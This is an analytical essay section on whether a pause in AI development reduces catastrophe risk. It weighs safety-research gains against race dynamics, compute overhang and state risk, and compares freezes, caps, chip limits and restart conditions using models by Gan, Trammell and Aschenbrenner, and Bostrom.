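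Nobody has measured how the hazard responds to a narrower lead, so this is only an illustration. Suppose the hazard varies inversely with the follower's catch-up time, so halving that time doubles the hazard. In Gan's model, chip growth during a one-year freeze cuts catch-up time from 12 months to 8.61. The race factor is then 12/8.61, or 1.39, and the net effect is 1.39 × 0.36, or about 0.50, so the freeze roughly halves the later hazard. The last two columns show the results if the hazard rises more steeply as the lead narrows.

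| Length of freeze | Safety factor | Race factor | Net effect | Net effect, race factor squared | Net effect, race factor cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 12 months | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 18 months | 0.21 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.02 |
| 24 months | 0.13 | 2.09 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 1.16 |

Under the simple inverse rule, a longer freeze is better throughout this range. Under the cube rule, a freeze of up to a year barely helps, and a two-year freeze raises the hazard by 16%.

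The result also depends on the safety yield, which is how much hazard safety research removes. With the inverse rule, a one-year freeze raises risk if the yield is below about 0.028 a month, a third of Gan's figure, and a two-year freeze raises risk if it is below about 0.031. The yield could be that low, since nobody has measured it, as Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

The size of the benefit depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with, though the test does not. Halving the hazard lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to 50%, and a 25% probability to 13%.

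Models of safety races give a rough idea of how large the race factor could be. When their probabilities are converted into hazards, halving the gap doubles the hazard in Armstrong and colleagues' example without luck and multiplies it by 1.3 to 1.4 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples with luck. In Stafford and colleagues' case of moderate enmity, the hazard rises by a factor of about 2.2 when a follower draws level. All of these factors are below the 2.8 that would cancel the benefit of a one-year pause. But if the safety yield were half of Gan's figure, the threshold would be 1.7, and a factor of 2 would make the pause harmful.

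An honest freeze would probably have a smaller race factor than the one in the table, because the shorter catch-up time matters mainly if the leader has to stop again or someone cheats. If the later race is no more dangerous than it would have been without the freeze, only the safety factor matters.

### Simulated risk, and who ends the danger

In Gan's simulations of a leader and a follower, a 12-month mutual pause cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%.

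These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from both. If the follower instead remains dangerous until it also finishes, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. The pause helps much less in this case because the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability, with less safety knowledge than the leader.

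The follower in the simulations keeps to a fixed path and never works harder or takes more risks when the gap closes, so the simulations do not settle the argument about narrower leads. They show how large such a reaction would have to be to cancel the benefit of a pause. A closer race would have to multiply the remaining hazard by about five to bring the 27% back up to 80%, and by about three to cancel the benefit of the 24-month pause when the follower's danger continues. The factor of five is higher than the 2.8 from the simple test mainly because the leader's research chips go to safety work during the simulated pause, so the leader learns about 2.2 times as fast.

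A pause of a given length helps less when takeoff is slower. If takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, the probability of catastrophe is 87% with racing, 26% with a 24-month pause, and 10% with a 36-month pause.

### The danger of standing still

A pause holds the world at its current level of technology, which may itself be dangerous. Economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call this danger state risk, as opposed to transition risk, which comes from developing something new. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that slowing all technology equally usually doesn't reduce state risk and may increase it.

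If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, each level adds its hazard multiplied by the time spent there to the cumulative hazard. A level with a hazard of 1% a year adds 0.2 if it lasts 20 years and 0.1 if it lasts ten. Moving faster cuts the time spent at every level, while stopping forever at any level with a positive hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain. If a shock returned the world to its state in 1924, for example, the hazard might be lower than today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again.

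This argument doesn't apply directly to a pause in which safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their result requires every technology to speed up or slow down together. In their example of what happens otherwise, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a safety term that falls as the years t pass, however fast technology advances. If technology grows more slowly than linearly with time, the total risk over the whole future is finite. If it grows faster than that, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A mutual pause on capability research is closer to this example, because it holds back the dangerous technology while safety knowledge keeps growing.

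Their argument is stronger against a pause that also slows safety work, or one that lasts so long that safety researchers run out of useful work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high, partly because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. This result depends on governments responding sensibly to the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a serious and lasting policy failure could reverse it.

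In Gan's scenario, a pause adds little state risk early in the takeoff but a great deal late in it. Pausing for 12 months at the start adds only about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, keeping the strongest system in use for just a month carries about a 45% chance of catastrophe. With ordinary safety research, a pause that starts after about month 16 of the 18-month takeoff does more harm than good, even without any rival.

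### Compute overhang

Chips that accumulate during a pause allow faster development afterwards. In Gan's calibration, a developer that pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff and then uses all its new chips finishes only about 5 months later than it would have without a pause. Its last and most dangerous systems therefore arrive after about 5 extra months of safety research, not 12.

Faster development lowers state risk by shortening the time spent with each dangerous system. Its effect on transition risk depends on whether rushing makes each advance more dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the transition hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed. When ζ is 2, an advance made twice as fast is twice as dangerous. When ζ is below 1, rushing lowers the total risk.

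Gan assumes that ζ is 1, in which case the faster progress after an early pause lowers the risk slightly. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer would pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that started after month 12.8 would raise the risk, since the developer would spend it holding a more dangerous system.

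The table shows the probability of catastrophe for a single developer after a one-year pause at the start. Without a pause, the probability is 75%. Gan reports most of these figures, and the 52%, 59% and 24% come from solving the same equations.

| After the restart | Ordinary safety research during the pause | Research chips moved to safety during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Development repeats its old pace | 40% | 15% |
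| All new chips in use, ζ = 1 | 52% | 20% |
| All new chips in use, ζ = 2 | 59% | 24% |

The overhang removes much of the benefit but does not cancel it. With ordinary safety research, the pause would fail to lower the risk only if ζ were close to 4, meaning an advance made twice as fast would be about eight times as dangerous. That seems steep, but nobody knows the true value. If AI agents did the research with little human supervision, a faster pace could leave people no time to notice a problem, and ζ might be well above 1.

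Gan also repeated the single-developer calculations with different assumptions about how productive safety research is, how much of it carries over to stronger systems, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff. A one-year pause with research chips moved to safety lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten versions, by 21 to 68 percentage points. These calculations don't include a rival, so the race factor would still have to be applied.

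### When to pause, and for how long

Under the break-even test, a pause should continue only while another month would remove a larger share of the later hazard than the closer race would add. With the inverse rule and Gan's catch-up times, the closer race adds about 2.6% a month in the first half-year of a freeze and about 3.5% a month by the end of the second year. Gan's constant yield of 8.3% stays well above these rates, but a yield that fell over time might not.

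In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety progress to be moderate until the first system with general human-level abilities exists. He expects it to then become very fast for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system, and to stay fast for about a year. After that, it would return to its old rate for several years and finally become very slow. For many assumptions about the danger, Bostrom finds that the best plan is to develop quickly until the first such system exists, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

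Bostrom counts delay as a harm because about 170,000 people die every day, and very capable AI might prevent many of those deaths. The analysis covers only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer wait for the same reduction in risk, so the delays Bostrom prefers are short partly because the analysis leaves those generations out.

Gan's calculations favour an earlier pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff, pausing at the start is best, because what is learned protects every later system. Waiting is better only if stronger systems make the research much more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. If research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the probability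 of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

Competition between developers is another reason not to pause too late. A late cap could let rivals catch up just before one of them builds a decisive system, when they may race hardest. A late freeze would do less harm in this respect, but any follower that secretly broke it would be close to building such a system.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, without estimating how likely each is. Several of them affect the race directly:

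- Developers may continue in secret, or the work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security could shift AI research to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.
- Hardware and algorithms may keep improving, which would lead to explosive progress when the pause ends.
- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, so that people refuse to pause later when it would help.

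The first two would weaken the safety factor and strengthen the race factor, because the developers that gained ground would also be the ones doing the least safety research.

### Terms that change the answer

The terms of a pause matter a great deal, and proposals differ widely. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. According to Gan's summary, they pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Amodei proposes a wait of only 60 to 90 days.

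#### Freeze or cap

A pause can raise or lower the hazard depending on whether followers also stop. Under a cap, a follower 12 months from catching up is 6 months away after half a year. With the inverse rule, the race factor is then 2 and the safety factor 0.60, so the cap raises the hazard by 19%. A six-month freeze, which stops followers too, lowers it by 30%. Under this rule, any cap longer than about a month raises the hazard.

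The inverse rule weighs heavily against caps because it makes the race infinitely dangerous when the follower catches up. If luck helps decide who wins, a tie is much less dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, closing the whole gap multiplies the hazard by only 1.4 to 1.6, so a one-year cap would still cut the hazard roughly in half. The case against a cap is therefore strongest where a small advantage reliably decides the race, and where the follower knows much less about safety than the leader.

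Whether Amodei's wait lowers the hazard depends on whether rivals also stop. At Gan's yield, 60 to 90 days of ordinary safety research lower the hazard by 16% to 23%. If every rival stopped for the same period, the race factor would be at most about 1.08, and the wait would still lower the hazard by 11% to 17%. If the follower continued at full speed for 90 days, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 9, the race factor would be 1.33, and the gain would disappear. A rival covered by the same law would have to wait when it reached the same level, which would restore the leader's advantage, but a Chinese rival outside the law would not have to wait.

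#### Limits on new chips

In Gan's model, catch-up time would not shrink if nobody added chips during a freeze. A one-year freeze would then multiply the later hazard by 0.36 instead of 0.50, and a two-year freeze by 0.13 instead of 0.26. There would also be no overhang.

This matters most for long pauses. If computing power doubled every six months through the five-year pause in Plan A, each side would end with about a thousand times as much as it started with, and by the square-root rule it could do research about 32 times as fast. Plan A's inspectors would count chips, so they could also verify a limit on their number. But companies need new chips to serve more customers, and a limit that kept both countries at their present totals would preserve the American advantage.

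A limit on chips would also keep slowing development after the pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power for research also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that growth in computing power will slow from about 2028, and the paper projects that this would delay agents from reaching month-long tasks until 2033 instead of 2029.

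Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on chips for experiments and not on researchers' labour. Their model therefore rules out a takeoff in which AI systems speed up research without more chips. Gan's model includes some of this speed-up. If the speed-up is strong, a limit on chips would slow development by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

#### Equal safety research

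Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research helps most when the takeoff is slow. In Gan's 36-month takeoff, a three-year pause leaves a 10.3% probability of catastrophe, of which 8.9 points come from the follower. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the probability would fall to 1.5%.

#### A gradual restart

Restarting at the old pace would keep the overhang from speeding up development, and after a year's pause it would take only an eighth of a developer's chips. Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe would be 2% if a developer put all its chips into safety for a year and then all its spare chips into safety during the slower takeoff. Under this plan, customers would receive nothing for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

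Another plan gives up less of that value, 4.1%, and leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Under this plan, the developer does only safety research for 7.5 months, then puts 21% of its chips into capability research, 40% into safety research and 39% into serving customers.

Competing developers would not keep to these shares voluntarily, because each could get ahead by using more of its new chips for capability research. The agreement would have to bind them for the whole takeoff, not just until the pause ended. This would also weaken the race factor, since a follower that had drawn closer could not speed up. Plan A includes a form of this before its pause, a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

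#### A fixed date or a safety condition

A pause with a fixed end is easier to agree on, but it ends on the same day whether or not safety research has succeeded. If the research yielded less than the break-even level, developers would restart in a closer race without enough safety progress to make up for it. A known end date also lets each side prepare to move quickly once the pause is over, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961.

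The alternative is to restart when the systems pass safety tests. Bostrom's model tests a system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the danger. A system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 50% risk fails half the time. Using the results to decide when to launch did better than choosing a date in advance, because safe systems launched sooner and dangerous ones waited longer. But such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if developers act on the results.

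A pause that ends only when a safety condition is met could last a very long time if research goes badly. Gan's ceiling on monthly risk, a related rule, delays development by 12 months at the assumed research yield, 25 months at half that yield, and 52 months at a quarter of it. The follower's catch-up time would keep shrinking throughout the pause unless the agreement also limited chips, so such a pause needs a chip limit more than a short pause with a fixed end does.
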